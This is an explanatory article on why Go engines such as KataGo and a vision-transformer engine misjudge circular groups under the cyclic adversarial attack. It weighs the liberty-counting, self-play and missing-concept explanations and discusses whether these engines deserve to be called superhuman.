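Miscounting liberties can't be the whole explanation for KataGo's misjudgment. Its inputs mark groups with up to three liberties, so the network receives the correct count for the ring in the diagram and would have to compute it only if the ring had four or more. Yet KataGo's confidence often stays high until just before the capture, when the ring normally has few enough liberties to be marked.

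A group with few liberties is not necessarily in danger, because a living group with two eyes may have only two liberties. The network must also determine whether the ring has eyes, or can make them by capturing the stones inside. In RobertJasiek's forum thread, Wu described information about both liberties and eyes spreading across the board step by step, and he called the error a misgeneralisation about the life and death of groups. Under this broader version of the hypothesis, the network might count one eye twice because information about it arrives from both directions.

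Rings also have unusual eyes. A hole in a group is a false eye if the opponent can cut off some of the stones around it and force the owner to fill it. On a ring, a hole that looks false can be a real eye, because the stones around it are also connected through the rest of the ring. Wang and colleagues quote Wu as saying that his first ring examples for KataGo's training varied the number of such eyes and liberties.

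The markers neither cause the error nor prevent it, since KataGo has them and Leela Zero doesn't, yet both misjudge rings.

Wu's comparison with a game of telephone also leaves out KataGo's global pooling layers, described in Wu's 2019 paper, which give every point the average and maximum of a set of numbers over the whole board. But a board-wide average mixes the ring's liberties with those of every other group, so it provides no obvious way to avoid counting a liberty twice.

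### Breaking the ring without changing the fight

One participant in the 2023 discussion doubted Wu's explanation because KataGo can solve simpler life-and-death problems in which a group has inner liberties. Wu replied that this supported his view, because the network handles inner liberties well until the surrounding group closes into a ring.

Wu had tested this by editing positions. When he broke a ring but kept the inner stones surrounded, the misjudgement disappeared. It made no difference whether most of the ring's liberties were outside it or shared with the group inside. In the forum thread, he explained that he also used KataGo's ownership predictions, which estimate which stones will survive, to follow how each edit affected each group. Across many positions, adding the connection that closed a ring caused the large error, while merely surrounding another group did not.

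Wang and colleagues similarly compared pairs of positions that differ by only one or two stones. They chose the changes so that the best move and the life or death of every group stayed the same.

| Source of the position | Change | Condition of the victim's group |
|---|---|---|
| Built by hand | Two neighbouring stones swap colours | Dead, with or without the ring |
| A researcher's game against KataGo | One stone changes colour | Dead, with or without the ring |
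| Adapted from a game by the adversary | One stone moves by one point | Alive, with or without the ring |
| Control, from the same game | One stone moves by one point | Ring already broken in both positions |

In the hand-built position, the change doesn't affect the score or any liberty count. In the researcher's game, it changes the score by at most one point, too little to affect who wins. Many KataGo checkpoints still evaluate the two versions of each position very differently.

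These tests are good evidence that the closed shape itself causes the error. The board is almost identical in both versions, so an unfamiliar or crowded board can't explain it. The tests don't show which calculation goes wrong. A small closed ring around an empty point is an eye, and the network might have learned to treat a large ring in much the same way. Changing a corner stone could also disturb that shortcut, since in ordinary play an enemy stone at the corner of an eye can help make the eye false.

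If the engine counts the ring's liberties repeatedly, its error would probably be larger when the ring has more liberties, and should also depend on how many laps the count can complete. There is no particular reason to expect either pattern if the engine treats the ring as an eye. Testing rings with different lengths and numbers of liberties could help separate these explanations, but no one appears to have published such measurements.

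An older experiment of Wu's supports one part of his hypothesis, that information travels from neighbour to neighbour. He trained small networks with too few layers to carry information across the whole board. When a large group had eyes at one end, they predicted that stones near the eyes would live, but the prediction faded further along the group. The experiment doesn't show that the information goes round a ring and gets counted again. When RobertJasiek asked whether Wu's account was guesswork, Wu replied, "Definitely it's not proven!"

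### Where the activity changes

Wang and colleagues also looked inside the network. Each main layer of Latest has 256 channels, each a grid with one number, called an activation, for every point on the board. The researchers compared these activations in nine checkpoints of the 40-block network: Latest, four earlier ones and four later ones, the last two of which had trained on ring positions. The oldest and newest checkpoints were each about a billion training steps from Latest, so both differed from it by a similar amount of ordinary training.

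All nine checkpoints evaluated the ring from the researcher's game without search. Up to about layer 11, their activations differed little from Latest's. After that, the newest checkpoint gradually diverged, and from about layer 21 both checkpoints with ring training differed sharply from the rest. Ring training apparently changed the later layers and left the early ones mostly unchanged.

At layer 26, two or three channels stood out, especially two that the researchers label M4 and K15. In these channels, Latest and the newest checkpoint differed across the whole board, not just around the ring. The same channels changed in Latest when the researchers broke the ring, both in this position and in the one built by hand. Retraining the network on rings therefore had much the same effect on these channels as breaking the ring.

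The channels also changed when the victim's group was alive, but less strongly. They showed nothing unusual in the control pair, where the ring was already broken, so an arbitrary one-stone change is not enough to produce the effect.

This is only a correlation, because the researchers recorded activations without altering them. The channels could contain the mistake or respond to one made elsewhere. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that layer 26 comes after the layers where the checkpoints first diverge, and that it may not be the root of the problem.

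M4 and K15 might reflect which player the network expects to win, rather than detect rings. If Latest wrongly considers a ring safe, breaking it changes that expectation, so the channels would change too. They would change less when the group was really alive, and not at all in the control pair. This would also explain why the activations change across the whole board and why, as the researchers found, their sign depends on whose turn it is. A better control would be a pair of positions without rings in which moving one stone changes the winner. If M4 and K15 responded just as strongly there, they would not be specific to rings.

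The usual way to test for a cause is activation patching. A researcher runs the network on two related positions, copies selected activations from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes. If copying channels M4 and K15 from the position with the broken ring corrected the evaluation of the intact ring, that would show they affect the error. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) applies this method to Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine whose network treats each of the 64 squares as a separate unit. The study uses a version that receives only the current position, because past positions make it harder to construct suitable pairs. KataGo's network also receives recent moves, so a similar study of rings would face the same difficulty.

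*Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) measures how much individual parts of an eight-layer chess network affect its choice of moves. For knight forks, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once, the most influential parts lie in deeper layers as the skill level rises. The method could also help show which layers of a Go network matter for a particular misjudgement.

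*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) uses KataGo's ownership predictions to map how groups of stones influence one another. The study checks these predictions against Leela Zero to make sure they don't reflect the quirks of a single engine. This check is generally sensible, but it could miss errors that both engines share, such as their misjudgement of circular groups.

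No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to trace the error with circular groups inside a Go network. In the 2023 discussion, a researcher who had worked on Leela Zero's policy network thought it would probably not be hard to get a rough idea of why the attack works. But the researcher also said a group studying a problem related to liberty counting had not got very far.

### An engine without convolutions

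Wu hypothesized that convolutional networks in particular cause the misjudgment. Tony Wang, one of the researchers behind the attack, asked in the same discussion whether the cause was the convolutional networks or AlphaZero-style training, since the affected engines used both. Wu said he had no idea whether a transformer would do better.

The team had already tried convolutional networks whose layers reach further across the board. This didn't help, but those networks had learned from KataGo's old games and might have picked up its mistakes. A cleaner test needed an engine without convolutions that had learned from its own games.

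In 2024, Tseng and colleagues built a Go engine with a vision transformer, a network that divides the board into patches of two by two points and can relate any two patches directly in every layer. It has 16 layers and uses the same inputs and output heads as KataGo. The researchers began with four layers, then moved to eight and 16, first training each larger network on games played by the smaller ones. None of the games came from KataGo. The whole process took 563 V100 GPU-days, less than 4% of what Latest needed.

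The transformer learned more slowly than a convolutional network and was weaker for the same amount of computing, but it became very strong. Tseng and colleagues estimate its rating at 3,863 with 32,768 visits a move, just below the highest human rating on record, 3,877, and at 3,974 with 65,536 visits. (FAR AI's *Vision transformer* page lists the lower rating as 3,877, possibly confusing it with the human record.) These estimates depend on the same uncertain chain of comparisons as the rating for Latest.

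Separate evidence from games against people makes it unlikely that the transformer was simply a weak player. On the server KGS, it reached ninth place with 65,536 visits a move. It also won two of three games against professionals, beating Yilun Yang and splitting two games with Ryan Li. In its loss to Li, it fell behind in the flying dagger joseki, which had troubled earlier engines too, and Li agreed to avoid that opening in the rematch. Three professional games are too few to measure its strength.

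Without further training, the original cyclic adversary won 2.5% of its games when the transformer used 512 visits, close to its 3.5% win rate against ELF OpenGo. Tseng and colleagues then trained the adversary against the transformer for another 409 V100 GPU-days, and it won 78% of its games at 65,536 visits. Kellin Pelrine also beat the transformer by hand at that setting.

One published game shows that even capturing the stones inside the ring may not be enough. The adversary has finished its inner group by move 49, and the transformer closes the ring around it at move 248. At move 255 the transformer captures the inner group, which would normally be a good defence. The adversary then builds another group in the same space. By move 283 the transformer can no longer save its ring, which it loses at move 335.

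For comparison, the researchers trained a ten-block convolutional engine in the same way. The adversary trained against the transformer also did well against this engine, so its strategy wasn't specific to transformers. Against the original adversary, the convolutional engine became vulnerable at a lower playing strength than the transformer did. The researchers take this as a sign that transformers may be slightly more resistant. The 2024 test of a hybrid engine, part convolutional and part transformer, also suggests this.

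Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks are not the cause of the weakness. The experiment shows that an engine can have the weakness without convolutions, but they may still contribute to KataGo's error. A transformer could learn a different faulty shortcut, or even pass counts between neighbouring patches although it doesn't have to. Repeated counting therefore remains a possible explanation for KataGo's error, but the short range of convolutions can no longer explain every engine's failure.

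Perhaps 16 layers are too few for a transformer to analyse a large ring. Tseng and colleagues tested this idea on smaller boards, where the task should be easier. The adversary still won on 13-by-13 boards, and the transformer misjudged a hand-built ring on an 11-by-11 board, even with 512 visits. They doubt that a few more layers would help, but they don't rule out that a much deeper transformer or another design would solve the problem.

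### Learning from an equal opponent

Convolutions are no longer a sufficient explanation, so Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining candidate. An engine that always plays opponents with its own strength and habits may learn a way of judging groups that works in its own games but fails on circular groups.

Rarity is part of this explanation, but Latest trained on more than 50 million games. Even if only one game in 10,000 contained a large ring whose safety was in doubt, which is a tenth of Wu's upper estimate, Latest would have trained on more than 5,000 examples. It might have learned something from them if rarity were the only problem.

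Self-play games could be much less useful for training when both players share a blind spot. Suppose that Black has a ring that White can capture, but the network wrongly rates it as safe. The same network chooses White's moves, so it undervalues attacking the ring and plays elsewhere. The ring survives, Black wins, and the value head learns from the result that the position was good for Black, which reinforces the original mistake.

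KataGo's training includes some protection against this. It adds random noise to the policy head's probabilities for the current move and makes the search spend a minimum number of playouts on any move it has tried. According to Wu's 2019 paper, that minimum is

$$n_{\text{forced}}=\sqrt{2\,P\,N}$$

where P is the move's probability after the noise and N is the total number of playouts. With a probability of 2% and 1,000 playouts, the attacking move gets at least six. In the invented example used earlier to explain long traps, the search would need about 100 visits below that move to discover a three-move capture, and about 10,000 to discover a five-move one. The noise could occasionally lead White to start an attack, but White would usually have to find several more moves that the network also rates poorly.

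KataGo's progress after it began training on ring positions fits this account, because self-play no longer had to produce them by chance. Wu reported large changes in the network's predictions within two months. He concluded that such rings must previously have been much rarer than the few tenths of a percent of games that now began with them. Most of the early improvement was in positions close to the capture, and he expected the network to learn about earlier positions only gradually. Learning from results should work in this order, because the network has to evaluate the final position correctly before it can learn which moves lead there.

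The transformer also became more vulnerable to the original adversary as self-play training made it stronger. Its judgement of rings was not necessarily getting worse, since stronger engines may also make fewer of the unnecessary defensive moves that save a ring by accident.

The self-play and network explanations can both be right. A participant in the 2023 discussion imagined a network that can't recognise rings in general but learns to avoid them in the top-left corner after losing there. When the attacker moves to another corner, the network learns to avoid rings there and forgets the earlier lesson. Tseng and colleagues' retrained engine did not forget its earlier lessons in this way, but it also failed to learn a general rule.

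Self-play is suspected largely by elimination and because all the affected engines learned this way. Tseng and colleagues leave open the possibility that the weakness comes from deep learning more generally. To test this, researchers could train two identical networks, one by self-play and one against a wide range of opponents, and then train a new adversary against each. If only the self-play engine lost to attacks using circular groups, that would be strong evidence that self-play is the cause. If both lost, changing the opponents would not be enough to fix the weakness. No one appears to have published such a comparison in Go.

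## What the blunders show about what the engines have learned

Whatever causes the error, KataGo's network may have no general way to tell whether an opponent can capture a group, or it may have one that fails in unfamiliar positions. The engine's forecasts during a losing game are a good place to start, because they show when it misjudges the position and by how much.

### Forecasts during a lost game

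When Latest loses to the cyclic adversary, its estimate of its winning chances often stays above 99% until one move before the capture. Wang and colleagues compared these estimates, made at 4,096 visits a move, with Latest's estimates in games against itself. In the games the adversary won, the estimates were less accurate than in self-play until about 40 to 50 moves from the end.

A collapse one move before the capture is consistent with that figure, because the engine often plays on for dozens of moves after losing its ring. The capture also comes at a different distance from the end in each game, so the error averaged across games falls more gradually than the forecast in any single game.

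Some of this error is unrelated to rings, because the early forecasts rest on the reasonable assumption that the victim will keep playing competently. The later forecasts are much harder to defend. Once the ring cannot escape, even a perfect player would lose it, so a forecast of 99% is wrong.

The adversary's forecasts are steadier and less confident than the victim's. Its value head was trained only on games against this victim, so it predicts the outcomes of these games better but does not necessarily evaluate board positions better in general.

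The two sets of forecasts differ most during ko fights. In the game described earlier in which Latest's estimate swung between 99% and below 1%, the swings from move 248 to move 272 came during a ko. Wang and colleagues had picked the game at random. A ko can decide whether a ring survives, so some movement is legitimate, but there is a limit to how often a consistent forecast can reverse. Suppose that a forecast of 99% later falls to 1% with probability x. After the fall, the player wins at most 1% of the time, so

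$$0.99\le (1-x)+0.01x,\qquad x\le 0.0101$$

A consistent forecaster should therefore have such a fall in at most about one game in a hundred. Latest's estimate reversed five times in 24 moves, the first time from 91%. Multiplying the limits for all five reversals gives a combined limit of about one in a billion.

The calculation assumes that both sides play as forecast. If they repeatedly give up winning positions, the true chances of winning swing too, and the adversary is weak enough to do this. The adversary's forecasts were steadier than Latest's over the same moves, which suggests that some of Latest's swings were spurious, but this is weak evidence because the adversary's forecasts already account for the victim's next mistake.

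### A simple rule that KataGo fails to follow

KataGo also mishandles a position that Wang and colleagues built by hand, apparently for a different reason. Michael Dennis, a member of the team, had designed a board of this kind before the attacks existed, and that board inspired the project.

In the hand-made position, Black's stones stand in separate columns and White has a large group on the right. If Black connects all the columns, they surround the white group, and Black captures it and wins. A simplified, invented version of the columns looks like this, with X as Black:

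```
  X a X c X e X
  X b X d X f X
```

White can separate two columns only by taking both points between them. If White plays a, Black replies at b, and if White plays d, Black replies at c. If White plays elsewhere, Black connects any two columns. Black always wins by following this rule, which is the same idea that makes a bamboo joint strong. Yet when KataGo plays both sides from the hand-made position, it loses as Black 40% of the time.

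Wang and colleagues conjecture that the plan is hard for KataGo because it is long and Black cannot afford a single slip. They compare it to a standard exercise in reinforcement learning in which a walker has to follow the edge of a cliff, where one wrong step ruins an otherwise good route. If White challenges Black n times and Black misses each reply with probability ε, Black wins with probability

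$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

If an engine has a 5% chance of missing the right reply to each of ten challenges, it will answer all ten correctly only about 60% of the time (0.95 to the tenth power), which is enough to produce the observed 40% losses. The search may not reveal much of the danger either, because the damage from a missed reply appears only much later, when the white group escapes.

In the ring attack, a single move often saves the ring, but the engine misses it because it wrongly rates the ring as safe. On the hand-made board, by contrast, the engine may judge most individual positions well and still fail to win. If this account is right, Black's losses should rise steadily as the plan gets longer, but nobody appears to have tested this by varying the number of columns.

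A hand-made position is also less useful to an attacker. Wang and colleagues point out that the victim might never allow it in a game, whereas the cyclic adversary starts from an empty board.

### Does KataGo lack a concept that beginners have?

Beginners soon learn to ask whether a group has two eyes and, if not, whether it will run out of liberties before its attackers do. The question is the same whether the stones form a line, a clump or a ring. The explainer *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* says its writer had been certain that strong engines knew these basic concepts, because Go has so few of them. The attack changed the writer's mind, because KataGo seemed to have learned something similar that worked well enough in training but failed against a determined opponent.

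Tseng and colleagues make the stronger claim that the best engines fail to represent cyclic shapes, a feature that amateurs learn easily, even after training on many examples in which these shapes decide the game.

Wu's hypothesis about repeated counting may explain how a network could learn something close to a concept instead of the concept itself. In ordinary games, a running total of liberties almost never differs from the true count, so the network could learn whichever is even slightly easier to learn.

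The explainer's readers argued over what this means for the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that different learners tend to arrive at the same basic concepts. One commenter considered KataGo's failure serious evidence against it, because liberties are a clear concept in a game with simple rules, yet the network had learned something almost the same but still wrong. Another thought it fairer to say that KataGo had nearly learned the natural concept, but not robustly. A third saw the adversary itself as a case of natural abstraction, applied to the errors in KataGo's concepts. The explainer's author suggested a reason for that view. People can describe the exploit in terms of living groups and capturing races, though it could have been a series of slightly odd moves that nobody could explain.

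Much of this dispute is about how good a substitute for a concept has to be before it counts as the concept itself. The practical question is whether KataGo needs more training examples or a different way of judging groups.

### Or does the concept fail in unfamiliar positions?

Wu's account also supports a milder explanation, that the network's learned concept of a safe group is mostly sound but fails on positions that were rare in training. If so, other rare patterns should also cause errors, and training on more examples of them should reduce those errors.

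*A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) describes such a case without a ring. In one problem, Black has to save a group with *ishinoshita*, a technique that involves letting the opponent capture several stones and then capturing in return. The solver proved that Black can live, but after one move in the problem its AlphaZero-style network rated White's position at 0.99 on a scale from -1 to 1, and in the next position at 0.61. The study suggests that such patterns may be too rare in the training data. This is only one problem, and the network is not KataGo's, but the solver's proof makes the error unusually easy to verify. KataGo's mistakes in the gift attack also involved a rare tactic and no ring.

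KataGo's early training on ring positions provides further support. Wang and colleagues found that more training data made networks of several designs more resistant to the original adversary, at roughly the same rate for each design.

However, the retrained engine's losses suggest that it had not learned a general rule for capturing races. Tseng and colleagues found that it still lost to new variants of the ring attack, although they say that a person who knows how to beat one of these attacks almost certainly knows how to beat them all. An engine that had learned a general rule should have coped with the variants, because they hardly change the right defence.

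Perhaps KataGo needed far more examples. In 2023, Wang and colleagues estimated by eye that their retrained adversary might need about 10,000 V100 GPU-days to win 90% of its games against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits. They thought that much more ring training could make exploiting KataGo take an impractical amount of compute. But the May 2024 network had received more than twice as much ring training, and Tseng and colleagues reached a 75% win rate against it at the same setting with only 293 additional GPU-days. They may have been lucky in the variant their adversary found, but the result gives little reason to think that KataGo was running out of weaknesses.

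Groups that almost form a ring complicate the claim that a concept is missing. In the game that Pelrine analysed move by move, the victim misjudged its group even though the ring was still one stone short of closing at the last chance to escape. Yet in Wu's edited positions, cutting the ring with enemy stones removed the error. The results probably differ because the victim could still fill the empty gap in Pelrine's game. Go players also treat stones that don't touch as one group when the opponent can't separate them. The network seems to follow a similar notion of connection, which is more sophisticated than the one in the rules, where stones must touch. Any method of adding up liberties along the group would have to carry the total across such gaps.

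With enough search visits, the engine often found the saving move, which also suggests that it can recognise the danger to some extent. But it found the move by playing out the capture, whereas a beginner can see the danger without reading thousands of variations. Playing out the capture requires only the rules of the game, so this is little evidence that the network has the concept.

The evidence suggests that KataGo's network has learned a substitute for the concept rather than nothing at all. The network can recognise connected groups, liberties and eyes well enough to play superbly in ordinary positions, but it has not learned a rule for combining them that works regardless of shape. Training on more examples has extended the range of shapes it handles, but no published experiment has shown that this teaches it the general rule.

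The explainer set out two possibilities in 2023. KataGo might have one or two bugs that training could remove, or it might have so many errors that a new exploit would be available after every repair. The attacks found by 2024 fit the second possibility better, although most of them still use rings.

### Should these engines be called superhuman?

The explainer's first title, *Go has been un-solved*, drew objections because a game is solved only when someone has worked out the result of perfect play, and nobody has done this for Go on a full-sized board. Tseng and colleagues quote Wu as calling even the 8-by-8 game only "tentatively (non-rigorously) solved". The explainer's author replied that people often use "solved" loosely for games in which computers are superhuman, and saw little risk of confusion in practice, but changed the title because readers' votes went against it. The new title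 says there are probably no superhuman Go engines because strong human players can beat the best ones.

A commenter replied that people were merely carrying out a strategy that a program had found with a large amount of computing. The author compared this to a chess player preparing for a match by using a computer to find a flaw in one of Magnus Carlsen's openings. If the player then beat Carlsen with it, the author argued, the player would still have won. The commenter thought the credit would be debatable if the player had first queried a simulation of Carlsen millions of times. The author answered that nobody can memorise so many lines, so the computer has to provide a general idea, as a human trainer might, and the player still has to apply it.

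This is a good defence of Pelrine's wins, but it doesn't show that KataGo is generally weaker than humans. Engines still beat people who play normally, and Wang and colleagues say that even top professionals normally can't beat KataGo at 100,000 visits. Another commenter called KataGo at that setting "strongly superhuman unless exploited by someone who knows its weakness".

The disagreement is largely about whether to judge an engine by its average result or its worst one. For example, two hypothetical engines, A and B, might each play 999 games against ordinary opponents and one against an opponent trained to exploit A.

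| | Engine A's chance of winning | Engine B's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Against an ordinary opponent | 99% | 90% |
| Against the exploiter | 3% | 90% |
| Average over the 1,000 games | 98.9% | 90% |
| Worst case | 3% | 90% |

Engine A is much stronger than engine B on average but far weaker in the worst case. The average depends on the mix of opponents, and engine B would have the better average too if the exploiter were the opponent in more than about 9% of the games.

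To pass Tseng and colleagues' test of human robustness, an engine must get good results even in the worst case. They describe an engine that passes as consistently superhuman. The standard depends on which opponents count and on whether the engine has to match an amateur, an expert or a world champion, and KataGo fails even the amateur version.

It therefore makes sense to call KataGo superhuman only with the qualification "in ordinary play." The explainer's author doubted that Carlsen has any flaw that a generally weak player could exploit the way the adversary exploits KataGo, and "superhuman" alone hides that difference.

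This weakness is also hard to detect from ordinary ratings. Suppose KataGo learned to judge rings perfectly, and this turned a loss into a win in 0.1% of its games, which is Wu's upper estimate for how often a ring's safety is in doubt. Its win rate against an equal opponent would rise from 50% to 50.1%, a gain of about 0.7 Elo points. A tester would need roughly a million games to distinguish that improvement from chance.
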